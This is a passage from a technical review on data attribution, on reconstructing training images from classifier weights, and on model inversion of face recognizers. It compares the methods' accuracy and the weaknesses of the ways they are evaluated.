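Here $\phi(x^*)$ is the compressed gradient of the output, $\Phi$ contains one compressed gradient per training example, and $\Phi^{\top}\Phi$ replaces the Hessian. $Q$ gives less weight to examples that the network already classifies with confidence. Park and colleagues average the results over several networks trained on random subsets and set small scores to zero. They designed the method for classification outputs, but one could apply it to a unit by using the gradient of the unit's activation for $\phi(x^*)$.

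"TRAK: Attributing Model Behavior at Scale" tested its scores by training networks on 100 random halves of the training set, five networks per half. The sum of the scores of the examples in each half was used to predict the networks' output on a test example. The correlation between the predicted and actual rankings of the 100 halves is called the linear datamodeling score. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and around 0 for a useless one. TRAK was as accurate as a method that requires training thousands of networks, and took 100 to 1,000 times less computing time.

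The same test works for image generators, where the output can be the model's error in removing noise from a particular image. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) uses 64 diffusion models for this test, each trained from scratch on a random half of the data. Text-to-image models are often too expensive to retrain this way. Researchers can instead train a finished model further on a few known pictures and check whether attribution ranks those pictures first for the images it then generates. This tests whether a method can find a known source, but not whether it can predict how the output would change if that source were removed from the training data.

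### How accurate attribution has become

TRAK did much worse on a more demanding test. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) removed a random 1 percent of CIFAR-10 and tried to predict the loss of one particular network, keeping its starting weights and the order of training examples the same. The correlation between predicted loss and actual loss after retraining was about 0.25 for existing methods and 0.96 for their own. On Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion weights, existing methods did no better than guessing, while MAGIC reached 0.97.

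MAGIC calculates the influence exactly instead of approximating the Hessian. It goes backward through every training update and records how each example's weight affected the final output. MAGIC also makes predictions for one particular network, which suits explanations because a visualization describes a unit in one network, not the average unit over many training runs.

The method is slow because each output requires its own pass, which takes three to five times as long as training the network. For a small CIFAR-10 network, a pass takes about 15 minutes on one graphics processor, so 1,000 visualizations would take about 250 hours. The training procedure must also be smooth, so that small changes in the weighting of examples do not cause erratic changes in the result. Many standard procedures must be modified to meet this condition.

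Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, reduce the cost by measuring mixtures of outputs. One backward pass can give the influence on any weighted sum of outputs, and their method SPELL chooses sums from which it can estimate the individual influences. They tested it on 500 outputs against 300 retrained models, with these linear datamodeling scores:

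| Method | CIFAR-10, 1% removed | CIFAR-10, 5% removed | Children's stories, 1% removed | Children's stories, 5% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC, 500 passes | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.995 | 0.996 |
| SPELL, 100 passes | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| SPELL, 50 passes | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.39 |

The stories come from TinyStories, a collection used to further train a small language model. At these budgets, high accuracy still requires close to one pass per output.

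A method with a high score might still miss the source of a copy. When researchers remove a random 1 percent of the data in each of 300 runs, any given photograph is missing from only about three. A method could miss that photograph's very large effect in those three runs and still rank the other 297 almost perfectly. A better test for copies is to remove the highest-ranked examples and retrain.

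*DATE-LM* (2025) tests data attribution on language models that learned false facts from altered training examples, such as ones with "Italy" replaced by "Canada". After researchers removed the ten examples that attribution ranked highest for each entity and retrained the models, the models repeated the false facts less often. Removing examples chosen by simpler methods had a smaller effect.

In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how repetition affects these methods. They taught a language model made-up functions, so that only known documents could be the source of each answer. When each function had one document, TRAK found it in about 90 percent of cases, but when each had 50 differently worded documents, TRAK found fewer than 10 percent of them. The success rate of EK-FAC, an approximation of influence functions that Roger Grosse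 and colleagues applied to large language models in 2023, fell from 70 to 45 percent. When the researchers added irrelevant documents phrased like the questions, TRAK found almost none of the right ones.

Much of the problem came from the loss. If a model gives the correct word a probability $p$, the gradient of the usual loss is proportional to $1-p$, so at $p = 0.99$ this factor reduces the gradient to a hundredth of its size. The words that the model has learned best therefore contribute almost nothing to the calculation, and averaging over a whole document dilutes their contribution further.

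Yu and colleagues removed the factor and averaged only the ten highest-scoring words in each document. In one setting with 50 documents per function, this raised the share of correct documents that a simple gradient method found from 1 to 100 percent. They also retrained a model on real facts without the highest-ranked documents. When they removed the most documents, accuracy fell by 8 percent if the original version of TRAK had ranked them and by 40 percent if the corrected version had.

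This matters for image classifiers too, because a network that has memorized a photograph often assigns its label a probability close to 1, which makes the gradient small. In theory, the inverse Hessian can offset the small gradient, because the curvature shrinks as well. But many methods add a constant to the Hessian to keep the calculation stable, and the memorized photograph can then appear to have little influence. None of these studies tested attribution on optimized images, so its accuracy on such images is unknown.

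### Concentrated and spread-out influence

If a unit's response to a visualization depends on one photograph, most of the influence should come from that photograph. If the response depends on a concept, the influence should be spread over many. The effective number of examples summarizes this. Set negative influences to zero, divide the rest by their total to get shares $s_i$, and compute

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i s_i^2}$$

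In an invented example, one photograph of a lipstick carries 60 percent of the influence and 400 others carry 0.1 percent each. The squared shares add up to $0.36 + 400 \times 0.000001 = 0.3604$. The effective number is the reciprocal of this sum, about 2.8, although 401 photographs have some influence. If 1,000 photographs each carry 0.1 percent, the effective number is 1,000.

Errors in the estimates can hide concentrated influence. Suppose the method assigns small false influences to a million unrelated photographs, and their sum equals the total true influence. The lipstick photograph's share then falls from 60 to 30 percent, and the effective number rises from 2.8 to about 11. Setting small scores to zero, as TRAK does, reduces this error but can make spread-out influence look concentrated. A researcher should therefore compare the effective number with those for held-out photographs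 from the same class, calculated with the same method and settings.

The brittleness test uses retraining to measure how far a prediction depends on a few training examples. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) describes it as counting how many of the most influential examples must be removed before the prediction changes. For a unit, one could count how many must be removed before its activation on the visualization falls by half. If removing a single photograph is enough, the unit's response to the visualization depends heavily on that photograph. One would still have to compare the two images to know whether the visualization is a near-copy.

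### Duplicates and copies that need no single source

Most attribution methods assume that the effect of removing a group of training examples is roughly the sum of the effects of removing each one. *Bergson* (2026), which describes a software library for data attribution, states this assumption explicitly. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) points out that ranking examples one by one ignores interactions between them. Duplicates are the clearest example of such interactions.

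Suppose the earlier imaginary data set has ten frames of one lighthouse, and a unit's activation on a copy of the fourth frame is $10(1 - 0.5^k)$ when $k$ of them are in the training set. With all ten, the activation is 9.99. Removing any one frame lowers it by about 0.01, so the ten individual effects add up to about 0.1. Removing all ten lowers it by 9.99, about a hundred times that sum. Ranking training examples by individual influence could easily place every lighthouse frame below an unrelated photograph.

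Training on random subsets doesn't necessarily solve this. If each subset contains 70 percent of the data, the chance that all nine other frames are missing is $0.3^9$, or about 1 in 50,000, so even 2,000 networks would probably not include one such case. With subsets of 10 percent, the chance is 39 percent, but networks trained on so little data may learn different things. As in the relabelling test, it is better to include or leave out each group of near-duplicates as a whole. The effective number should also count each group as one example, with its influence measured by removing the entire group.

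In the opposite case, a visualization nearly copies a training photograph but would appear even without it. For example, if a visualization matches one of 1,000 separate photographs of the same flag, attribution correctly gives that photograph almost no influence, because the network learns the flag from the others. Removing all 1,000 photographs would show that the visualization depends on the group.

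A generator can produce the same pattern. If it has stored a lipstick photograph and the explained network only recognizes lipsticks, removing the photograph from the explained network's training data changes little. The researcher would have to repeat the attribution for the generator, this time explaining the similarity between its output and the photograph. If the photograph has a large influence in the generator and almost none in the explained network, the copy most likely came from the generator.

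## Recovering training images from a classifier's weights

Data attribution scores known training examples one by one, but for some small classifiers, a search that uses only the weights can return recognizable training images. *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks* (Haim, Yehudai and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this for networks trained on 500 images. Later studies disagree about how far to trust such a result when the training set isn't available for comparison.

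### An equation that links the weights to the images

The method applies to networks that separate two classes. Each training image $x_i$ has a label $y_i$ of +1 or −1, and the network's output $\Phi(\theta;x)$ is a single number whose sign gives the predicted class. $\theta$ is the list of all the weights. Training minimizes the logistic loss, $\log(1+e^{-y\Phi})$, which gets closer to zero as $y\Phi$ rises but never reaches it. The weights therefore keep changing even after the network labels every training image correctly. With a step size of $\eta$, each update adds

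$$\eta\sum_i \frac{y_i\,\nabla_\theta \Phi(\theta;x_i)}{1+e^{\,y_i\Phi(\theta;x_i)}}$$

to the weights. Here $\nabla_\theta\Phi$ is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. The denominator reduces the contribution of images that the network already classifies with confidence. For example, the factor for an image with $y\Phi = 10$ is about 148 times as large as for one with $y\Phi = 15$. As the outputs grow, nearly all of the change comes from the images with the smallest $y\Phi$, which are closest to the decision boundary. These images are "on the margin".

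Haim and colleagues rely on a theorem by Kaifeng Lyu and Jian Li, and by Ziwei Ji and Matus Telgarsky, about where this process leads. If training runs long enough in very small steps, the weights settle into a fixed direction, and in that direction

$$\theta = \lambda_1 g_1 + \dots + \lambda_n g_n, \qquad \text{where } g_i = y_i\,\nabla_\theta\Phi(\theta;x_i)$$

The coefficients $\lambda_i$ are nonnegative, and $\lambda_i$ is zero for every image not on the margin. The trained network's weights are therefore a weighted sum of gradients at the margin images.

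The theorem requires the network to be homogeneous, which means multiplying all the weights by a number multiplies the output by a fixed power of that number. ReLU networks have this property if they have no skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it, and no constant offsets after the first layer. The network must also classify every training image correctly.

Haim and colleagues treat the weights as known and the images as unknown. They start with $m$ images of random noise, give half of them each label, and adjust the images and their coefficients together to minimize

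$$L = \big\|\,\theta - \lambda_1 g_1 - \dots - \lambda_m g_m\,\big\|^2$$

Each $g_i$ now depends on a candidate image instead of a training image. The researchers add penalties for negative coefficients and for pixel values outside the normal range. Since an outsider would not know how many training images there were, they set $m$ to at least twice the true number. Extra candidates do no harm, because they can get a coefficient of zero or duplicate another candidate.

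There is some reason to expect this to work, because there are more equations than unknowns. The CIFAR-10 network in their main experiment has about 4.07 million weights, and each supplies one equation, while 500 CIFAR-10 images contain about 1.54 million pixel values. But the equations are nonlinear and may be partly redundant, so having more equations than unknowns does not guarantee a unique solution.

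### Results on small images

Haim and colleagues trained two networks, each with two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons. One learned to tell odd from even digits in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and the other to tell animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10. Each trained on 500 images for a million passes through the data. The MNIST network labelled 88.0 percent of its test images correctly and the CIFAR-10 network 77.6 percent, so both had learned something general as well as fitting their training images.

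For each network, the researchers ran the search 100 times with different settings and 1,000 candidates per run. Some candidates turned into training images and others ended as noise. The 45 best results for each network are grainy but clearly match particular training digits, animals or vehicles. Haim and colleagues are not sure what causes the grain. The search problem may be too hard to solve exactly, or training may have stopped before the equation held exactly.

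They picked out these results by comparing all 100,000 candidates with the training set using SSIM, a similarity measure. With so many candidates, some will resemble a training image by chance. Counting equally good matches to 500 held-out images would show how many. However, the good matches were to training images on the margin, as the theory predicts. This is evidence against chance, because there is no obvious reason why chance matches would favour those images.

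Starting training from very small weights and training for longer both improved the recovered images, while larger training sets made recovery harder. The method also worked on a network with offsets in all its hidden layers, which the theorem does not cover. Recovery was harder from convolutional networks, which include most of the classifiers that researchers have visualized.

### Why activation maximization misses these images

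Both methods adjust pixels to optimize a quantity computed from a fixed network. Activation maximization maximizes a single activation, one image at a time, while the weight search optimizes a whole set of images together so that they account for millions of weights.

The two methods also favour opposite kinds of image. The weight equation includes only margin images, which have the weakest output of the training images in their class. A search for the strongest output moves away from them.

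Haim and colleagues compared the weight search with maximizing or minimizing the network's output. In a toy problem with 20 training points on a circle, the weight search recovered all 20, while optimizing the output found 7, all at peaks or troughs of the output. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, maximizing the output gave noisy, blurred pictures typical of a class, but the weight search recovered dozens of training images from the same networks. A class visualization that resembles no photograph is therefore weak evidence that the network has stored no training images.

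The hidden units revealed little more about the training images. For a neuron in the first layer, activation maximization returns a picture of the neuron's weights, as in the small face network described earlier. Haim and colleagues looked at all 1,000 sets of first-layer weights and found that no more than three or four resembled a training image. Most of the information about the images must be spread over many units, so a method that examines one unit at a time can't recover it.

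The gap between the methods narrows in networks with built-in symmetry. *On the Reconstruction of Training Data from Group Invariant Networks* (Elbaz, Yehudai and colleagues, 2024) studied networks designed to give the same output for an image and its transformed copies, such as its mirror image. It measured structural dissimilarity, which is lower for a closer match. With 50 training images and left–right mirroring, the average on MNIST was 0.482 for activation maximization and 0.464 for the weight search. On CIFAR-10, the averages were 0.446 and 0.346. Both methods tended to return a symmetric blend of an image and its mirror image.

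Part of the reason is that once a search reaches a symmetric image in such a network, every further step keeps it symmetric. It is unclear why searches that start from random noise drift toward symmetric images. On MNIST, generating the candidates with an untrained convolutional network, which favours smooth natural shapes, reduced the dissimilarity of the weight search from 0.464 to 0.285. A symmetric blend could easily be mistaken for a learned concept, although it comes from one training image and the design of the network.

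### Larger photographs

*Reconstructing Training Data From Real World Models Trained with Transfer Learning* extends the weight search to photographs of 224 by 224 pixels. In that study, a large pretrained network turns each photograph into an embedding of 768 numbers, and a small network with 500 hidden neurons learns to classify the photographs from the embeddings alone. This is a common way to build a classifier from little data. With 100 training photographs of food or of plants and animals, nearly all of the two-class versions were more than 95 percent accurate on new photographs.

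The search recovers embeddings. To turn each one into a picture, a second search looks for an image with a similar embedding. Many of the resulting pictures clearly resemble particular training photographs. As before, recovery worked best near the decision boundary.

For one of the networks, the method worked without unusually long training. The number of well-recovered embeddings rose between about 1,000 and 2,000 updates and then levelled off, while accuracy on new photographs kept improving until 10,000 updates. But all these classifiers used weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, and the method is known to work much worse without it.

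The second search has the same problem with the prior. Even the true embedding of a training photograph is not enough to recover the exact photograph. For CLIP embeddings, the researchers used a trained generator, whose pictures looked natural and often showed the right kind of object even when the recovered embedding was poor. The details in a convincing picture of a pizza may therefore come from the generator.

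### Searches that return their starting images

The search needs a starting point, and Runkel, Gandikota and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Reconstruction*, found that this choice can decide the outcome. They first used a more direct version of the problem: find images such that a classifier trained on them ends up with the known weights. The classifiers separated two classes of CIFAR-10 pictures. They started the search from random noise, from the true training images, or from CIFAR-10 pictures that the classifier had never seen, and measured the squared distance between the known weights and the weights that the result produced:

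| Start of the search | Error, linear classifier | Error, one hidden layer | What came back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.0011 | 0.00006 | Noise |
| Training images | 0.0014 | 0.0017 | Training images |
| Unseen CIFAR-10 images | 0.0030 | 0.0064 | The same unseen images |

The error was small in every case. It was two to four times as high for the unseen images as for the true ones, so it carries some information. But noise had the lowest error, so choosing the set with the lowest error would have selected noise instead of the true training set.

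Runkel and colleagues then tested a version of the Haim method for more than two classes. When they started it from unseen CIFAR-10 images, most results again resembled the starting images, although one real training image appeared. Starting from random noise gave better results, but only when the noise strength was carefully chosen. Even then, realistic pictures were not always training images. Of five plausible results that the paper displays together, four were among the ten closest to a training image, while the fifth looked about as convincing but ranked only 51st.

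Starting from real photographs is an artificial test, since few people would try to recover unknown images that way. But it proves that a realistic result with a small error need not come from the training data.

One remedy is to accept only results that many searches reach. The transfer-learning study takes this approach because turning one embedding into a picture takes about 30 minutes, so inspecting 25,000 candidates is impractical. The researchers sorted the candidates from many runs into 1,000 groups of similar embeddings, averaged each of the 45 largest groups, and converted only the averages. Many of the pictures matched training photographs, although the researchers had not used the training set to select them.

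If runs from different starting points produce the same image, that image is less likely to be left over from one particular start. It could still be an image that was not in the training set but solves the equation just as well as the training images do.

### Merging and splitting training points

*No Prior, No Leakage* (Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues, 2025) proves that such alternative solutions exist. The simplest case has two training points, (1,1) and (1,−1), both labelled +1, and a classifier with output $w\cdot x = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. The gradient of this output with respect to the weights is $x$, so the weight equation becomes $w = \sum_i \lambda_i y_i x_i$.

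Both points must have an output of at least 1, and the smallest weights that achieve this are (1,0). With a coefficient of ½ for each point, the equation holds:

$$\tfrac12(1,1) + \tfrac12(1,-1) = (1,0)$$

Two other sets of points give the same weights:

$$1\cdot(1,0) = (1,0), \qquad \tfrac12(1,5)+\tfrac12(1,-5) = (1,0)$$

The first replaces both training points with their average, (1,0), which was never in the data. The second moves each point four units away from its true position. Every point in all three sets has an output of exactly 1, so checking which points lie on the margin can't identify the real training set. Retraining can't either, because the smallest suitable weights are (1,0) for each set. All of this would still hold if the 5 were replaced with a million.

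Activation maximization gives the average here too. Among all points at distance 1 from the origin, $w\cdot x$ is largest at (1,0). A viewer might reasonably interpret this point as what the two training points have in common, or might mistake it for a recovered training point.

The same thing happens inside ReLU networks. As long as a ReLU neuron is switched on, its output is a straight-line function of its input. Suppose two training points have the same label and switch on exactly the same neurons. Their gradients then average in the same way as the points do, so one can merge them into

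$$x_{\text{merged}} = \frac{\lambda_1 x_1 + \lambda_2 x_2}{\lambda_1+\lambda_2}$$

with coefficient $\lambda_1+\lambda_2$, and the equation still holds. Conversely, one can split a point into two that lie on opposite sides of it, provided that neither move switches a neuron on or off or changes the predicted class.

That condition usually limits how far apart the new points can be. But if the training data have no extent in some direction, a fully trained two-layer network does not depend on that direction. Refael and colleagues prove that sets of points arbitrarily far from the true data can then satisfy the equation. For example, if a corner pixel is 0 in every training image, no neuron depends on it, so one image can be split into two with corner values of +100 and −100.

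Anyone who knows that pixel values lie between 0 and 1 would reject those two images. This knowledge is the "prior" in the paper's title, and Haim and colleagues did use the allowed pixel range. It doesn't rule out merging, though, because the average of two images within that range is also within it.

Experiments confirm that the prior matters. Refael and colleagues trained a network on 500 random points at distance 1 from the origin and started searches at various other distances. All the searches reached nearly the same objective value, between 330 and 332, but those that started further from the true distance ended further from the data. In a second experiment, they added a constant to every pixel of the CIFAR-10 training images without adjusting the search to account for it. With a shift of 0.5, the results kept vague features of a few training images and looked like averages of several.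 With a shift of 5, recovery failed completely.

These shifts represent an outside attacker's situation better than an auditor's, since auditors normally know how a network's inputs are scaled. The averages matter more for explanations, because an average of several animals might look like a general picture of the class even though it would come from a few stored images that the equation doesn't separate.

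Refael and colleagues also conclude that more thorough training makes a network less vulnerable, whereas Haim and colleagues recovered better images after longer training. These findings are compatible because the proof is about how far a solution can lie from the training data, while the experiments show which solution a search finds from a sensible starting point. Longer training can make the true images fit better without eliminating the other solutions.

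### When the weights do determine the images

Merging and splitting work because the neurons respond in straight lines. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Data Reconstruction*, analyse two-layer networks whose neurons instead raise their input to a power $\alpha$:

$$\Phi(x) = \sum_j a_j\,(w_j\cdot x)^{\alpha}$$

If $\alpha = 1$, the images enter the weight equation only through the sum $\sum_i \lambda_i y_i x_i$, so all three sets in the example above look the same. If $\alpha = 2$, they enter only through a table of products of coordinates, $\sum_i \lambda_i y_i x_i x_i^{\top}$. With the coefficients from the example, the tables are

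$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&25\end{pmatrix}$$

for the true points, the merged point and the distant pair. The table tells these three apart. But the points $(\sqrt2,0)$ and $(0,\sqrt2)$, again with coefficients of ½, give the same table as the true points, so some ambiguity remains.

If $\alpha = 3$, products of three coordinates also enter. The weighted sum of the cubed first coordinates is 1 for the true points and about 1.41 for the rival pair, which rules out the rival pair. Shen and colleagues prove that for any power of 3 or more, the weights determine all the margin images exactly, apart from their order. The proof assumes that all images have length 1, that no training image is a weighted sum of the others, and that the hidden neurons are numerous and varied enough.

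For images, the last assumption requires a very large network. When $\alpha = 3$ and each image has $d$ pixel values, the network needs at least $d(d+1)/2$ hidden neurons, which is 3 for $d = 2$, 307,720 for MNIST and about 4.7 million for CIFAR-10. The networks in the paper's image experiments have 1,000 neurons per hidden layer, so the proof does not cover them. With 500 CIFAR-10 images, recovery depended heavily on the search settings, and a single run often produced only a few reasonable pictures.

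The assumption also requires margin images that span every direction in pixel space, which for CIFAR-10 takes at least 3,072 images. In a network that satisfies the equation, each hidden neuron's weights are a weighted sum of the margin images. If every margin image is 0 at a corner pixel, every neuron gives that pixel zero weight, and the neurons cannot be varied enough for the proof. The theorem about unlimited splitting assumes that the margin images do not span every direction, so the two results do not contradict each other. A training set of 500 images is too small for that, so splitting is possible.

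### A law for the number of weights

*A Law of Data Reconstruction for Random Features (and Beyond)* (Iurada, Bombari and colleagues, 2026) relates recovery to the size of the network. It studies networks whose first layer has fixed random weights, so only the second layer learns. Such a network needs about $n$ trainable weights to fit the labels of $n$ images. Determining the images themselves requires fixing $d$ values per image, so one would expect to need at least $dn$ trainable weights.

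The experiments match this. With 100 CIFAR-10 pictures of frogs and trucks, $dn$ is 307,200. The recovery error stayed high when the network had fewer weights than that and dropped when it had more. With ten times as many weights, all 100 recovered pictures looked the same as the originals. In another run, some of them came back as photographic negatives, because the equation for ReLU neurons in this type of network does not reliably fix the sign of an image. An audit should therefore also compare recovered images with negatives of the training images.

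Splitting fails in these networks because the random first layer responds to every pixel, including those in a corner that is always black. Changing that corner switches some neurons on or off, and the changes no longer cancel. Networks like those of Haim and colleagues, whose first layer is trained from tiny starting weights, learn to depend almost entirely on directions in which the training images vary. So the small starting weights that improved recovery in practice also bring a network closer to the case where rival solutions can lie far away.

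The proof of the law is narrower than the experiments. It assumes knowledge of the space spanned by the hidden-layer responses to all the training images, while the search uses only one list of trained weights from that space. The proof shows that every recovered image is close to some training image, but it rules out recovering the same training image more than once only for training sets of two images. Iurada and colleagues leave open whether every perfect solution of the search problem is the true training set.

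*Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees* (Tansley, Makhlouf and colleagues, 2026) closes part of this gap. It proves that in a wide enough network of the same type, an exact solution of the search problem contains an approximate version of every training image. The proof requires smooth, bounded activation functions, so it doesn't cover ReLU. The required width depends on a constant that the paper doesn't give, so readers can't use the theorem to check whether a particular network is wide enough.

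They also have a practical remedy for splitting in networks whose first layer learns. Without weight decay, every update to the first layer is a sum of multiples of the training images. The difference between the layer's final and starting weights therefore reveals the subspace the images span, and one can confine the search to it. For 100 CIFAR-10 images, this reduces each candidate from 3,072 unknown numbers to 100 and excludes the split images with impossible corners. In a test on artificial data, recovery needed only about half as many neurons. Confining the search does not exclude merged images, because an average of two training images also lies in the subspace.

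### How far this reaches

The successful recoveries come from small training sets. Tansley and colleagues used 10 or 100 CIFAR-10 images. Iurada and colleagues used 100 images for two-layer networks but only 10 for residual networks, which are closer to modern image classifiers. *ImpMIA* (2025) reports that methods based on the Haim equation are limited to a few thousand training examples, mostly with simple fully connected networks.

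The law suggests that this will not change soon for classifiers like CaffeNet. ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs contain about 200 billion pixel values at 224 by 224 pixels, while CaffeNet has roughly 60 million weights. Iurada and colleagues suspect that recovering an entire training set is impossible when there are far fewer weights than pixel values, because the weights can't hold that much information. Individual photographs may still be recoverable, since a network with room for only a small fraction of its training data could store a few unusual examples in full.

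Several methods also need more than the finished network. Iurada and colleagues use the starting weights of the last layer, and Tansley and colleagues use those of both the first and last layers. Developers rarely publish starting weights, but a laboratory that audits its own network can save them.

An auditor who has the training set can skip the search from noise. *ImpMIA* takes a pool of real candidate images and identifies which ones the network trained on by finding those that best satisfy the weight equation. Every candidate is real, so merged and split images can't appear. If the pool includes held-out photographs, the auditor can measure how often an unseen image fits the equation equally well. The auditor could also add the photograph that a visualization seems to copy, but a good fit would mean only that the photograph helped shape the weights, not that the visualized unit responds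 to it.

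## Reconstructed faces: a person's likeness or a stored photograph

Model inversion optimizes an image until a face recognizer assigns it to a chosen person. It is a form of activation maximization in which the recognizer is the network being explained and the unit is its output for that person. Privacy researchers developed it as an attack, to find out whether someone who obtains a recognizer could learn what the people in its training data look like. It maximizes a single output, unlike recovery from weight equations.

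Methods for reconstructing training data overlap with those for explaining networks. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, compare ten reconstruction methods, including DeepDream, which was originally an interpretation tool. DeepDream optimizes an image to raise a class score, subject to hand-designed penalties.

### From single pixels to a face generator

Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart (2015), in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, trained three recognizers on photographs of 40 people, with seven photographs of each. Starting from all zeros, they followed the gradient to minimize

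$$c(x) = 1 - f_y(x) + \mathrm{AuxTerm}(x)$$

where $f_y(x)$ is the probability that the recognizer gives to person $y$. The last term can include anything else the searcher knows about the image. They set it to zero, so the search simply raised the probability.

They then asked online workers to match each result to one of five photographs, or to answer that the person was not among them. For the simplest recognizer, workers picked the right person up to 87 percent of the time when that person was present. The workers saw a photograph of the target that the recognizers had not trained on, so the test measured likeness to the person. A result could have passed whether it copied one training photograph or blended all seven.

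For the simplest recognizer, one can work out which is more likely. It has no hidden layers, and each training photograph $x_i$ changes the weights for person $k$ by

$$\Delta w_k = \eta\,\big(\mathbf{1}[y_i=k] - p_k(x_i)\big)\,x_i$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $p_k(x_i)$ is the probability the recognizer gives to person $k$, and the bracketed indicator is 1 if the photograph shows that person and 0 otherwise. Training therefore adds the person's own photographs to the weights and subtracts everyone else's. A search that starts from zeros only ever adds multiples of these weights, so apart from traces of the starting weights, its result is a mixture of training photographs. That is class likeness, unless one photograph was so hard to classify that it dominates the sum.

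The other two recognizers made fewer errors on new photographs but gave blurrier reconstructions. A blurry reconstruction therefore doesn't show that a network has learned little about a person.

Later work searches inside a face generator. *The Secret Revealer* (2020) trained one on public pictures and reported about 75 percent better identification accuracy than earlier work. Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, give the general form of these searches:

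$$w^* = \arg\min_w \,\big[-\log P_T(y \mid G(w)) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{prior}}(w)\big]$$

Here $w$ is the generator's code, $G(w)$ the face it produces, $P_T$ the recognizer's probability, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{prior}}$ a penalty on unlikely faces, weighted by $\lambda$. This is the generator-based search from 2016, except that it maximizes a probability instead of an activation. A search can raise one person's probability by lowering everyone else's score, so the result may exaggerate whatever distinguishes that person from the other people in the training data.

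The generator usually trains on pictures of other people, in which case it can't have stored a photograph of the target. It may still copy its own training data.

### Three results with the same score

Photographs of lipsticks differ in colour, angle and background, so a close match to one of them is easy to notice. Photographs of one person all show the same face, and in many collections they are also cropped and aligned, so a general likeness of the person resembles every photograph in the class.

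Suppose a recognizer trains on 50 photographs of an actor. In one of them he squints into the sun and has a plaster on his chin. A search for his name could return any of these:

- his face with an ordinary expression, which the recognizer could have learned from many of the photographs
- the squint, the plaster and the same shadows, which suggest that the recognizer stored that one photograph
- the face of a stranger, which the recognizer nevertheless assigns to the actor.

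All three can have a probability of 0.99. Someone who knows the actor would see that the third is wrong. Telling the first two apart requires comparing the result with individual photographs, including some of him that the recognizer was not trained on.

The average image of a class is another useful control. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) tested whether someone could reconstruct individual training images from the messages exchanged during a model audit. The images showed ordinary objects and food. The reconstructions scored 12.4 decibels on a standard measure of pixel accuracy, where higher is better, and the average image of the class scored 12.6. By that measure, the reconstructions revealed nothing about the individual image beyond its class. The average is hard to beat because blurring keeps pixel errors small, and a sharp likeness in a different pose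 would probably also score lower than the average.

### A second classifier as the judge

Researchers usually score model inversion by training a second classifier on the same photographs and labels, then counting how many reconstructed images it assigns to the target person. They reason that an image that exploits a quirk of one network should fail on another. Nearly all recent studies use this score, including *Confidently Wrong* (November 2026).

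Ho and colleagues tested the reasoning directly. They collected optimized images that the first network assigned to the target but that did not look like the target, and passed them to a second classifier. For comparison, they took the same number of photographs of unrelated people and gave each a random name from the training data. These are the shares that the second classifier assigned to the given name:

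| Training data | Second classifier | Optimized images that don't resemble the target | Unrelated natural faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceScrub, 530 people | Inception-v3 | 89.04% | 0.94% |
| FaceScrub, 530 people | MaxViT | 73.95% | 0.22% |
| CelebA, 1,000 people | FaceNet112 | 97.55% | 0.00% |

Ho and colleagues connect these failures to adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to mislead a network. The familiar kind changes a picture imperceptibly but makes the network label it differently. A stranger's face that a recognizer assigns to the actor fits a less familiar kind, called Type I, in which the picture changes completely and the label stays the same. Adversarial examples often mislead several networks trained on similar data for the same task, so the second classifier is likely to make the same mistake as the first.

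A weakness of the comparison is that the natural faces had random names, while the search had selected the optimized faces for their effect on a similar network. Some of the optimized faces may also share the target's jaw or hairline without being recognizable. A closer control would use real strangers whom the first network already mistakes for the target. Even so, the gap shows that a low error rate on natural photographs is weak evidence of a low error rate on optimized ones.

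Ho and colleagues found this problem in all 27 combinations of search method, network, data and defence they examined. In the 23 without a defence, the second classifier accepted between 41 and 99 percent of the images that did not show the target. In the four with a defence against inversion, it accepted between 15 and 41 percent.

In one FaceScrub setup, the second classifier accepted 94.58 percent of the images that did show the target and 90.09 percent of those that did not. Only 28.37 percent of all the images showed the target. Among the images that passed, the share was

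$$\frac{0.2837 \times 0.9458}{0.2837 \times 0.9458 + 0.7163 \times 0.9009} \approx 0.294$$

Passing the test raised the chance that an image showed the right person from 28.4 to 29.4 percent, so the test was almost useless here.

An even more extreme case used a generator trained on 1,336 faces from works of art. The second classifier accepted 72.50 percent of the results, but only 1.56 percent showed the target.

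### A language model as the judge

To decide which images showed the target, Ho and colleagues mostly used Gemini 2.0, a language model that also accepts images. They gave it each result with four real photographs of the target and asked whether they all showed the same person, telling it to allow for differences in age, lighting, hairstyle and glasses. Gemini was trained on much broader data for other purposes, so an image optimized to mislead a face classifier should be less likely to mislead Gemini.

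On real FaceScrub photographs, Gemini answered yes for 93.84 percent of pairs showing the same person and 4.41 percent of pairs showing different people. Four people each rated 300 optimized images, and Ho and colleagues kept the 215 on which at least three agreed. These were harder for Gemini, which accepted 95.16 percent of the images that people had accepted but also 22.88 percent of those that people had rejected. Leaving out the images on which people disagreed probably made the test easier.

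An error rate of 22.88 percent can matter a great deal when few images are correct. If these rates applied to the FaceScrub setup above, Gemini's 28.37 percent would mean that only about 8 percent of the images showed the target:

$$\frac{0.2837-0.2288}{0.9516-0.2288} \approx 0.076$$

They can't apply everywhere, since Gemini accepted only 1.56 percent of the art generator's results. But the calculation shows that the replacement judge may also overstate how often the search succeeds. It still did better than the second classifier in a separate comparison with human ratings, wrongly accepting 15.13 percent of the images while the classifier wrongly accepted 43.70 percent.

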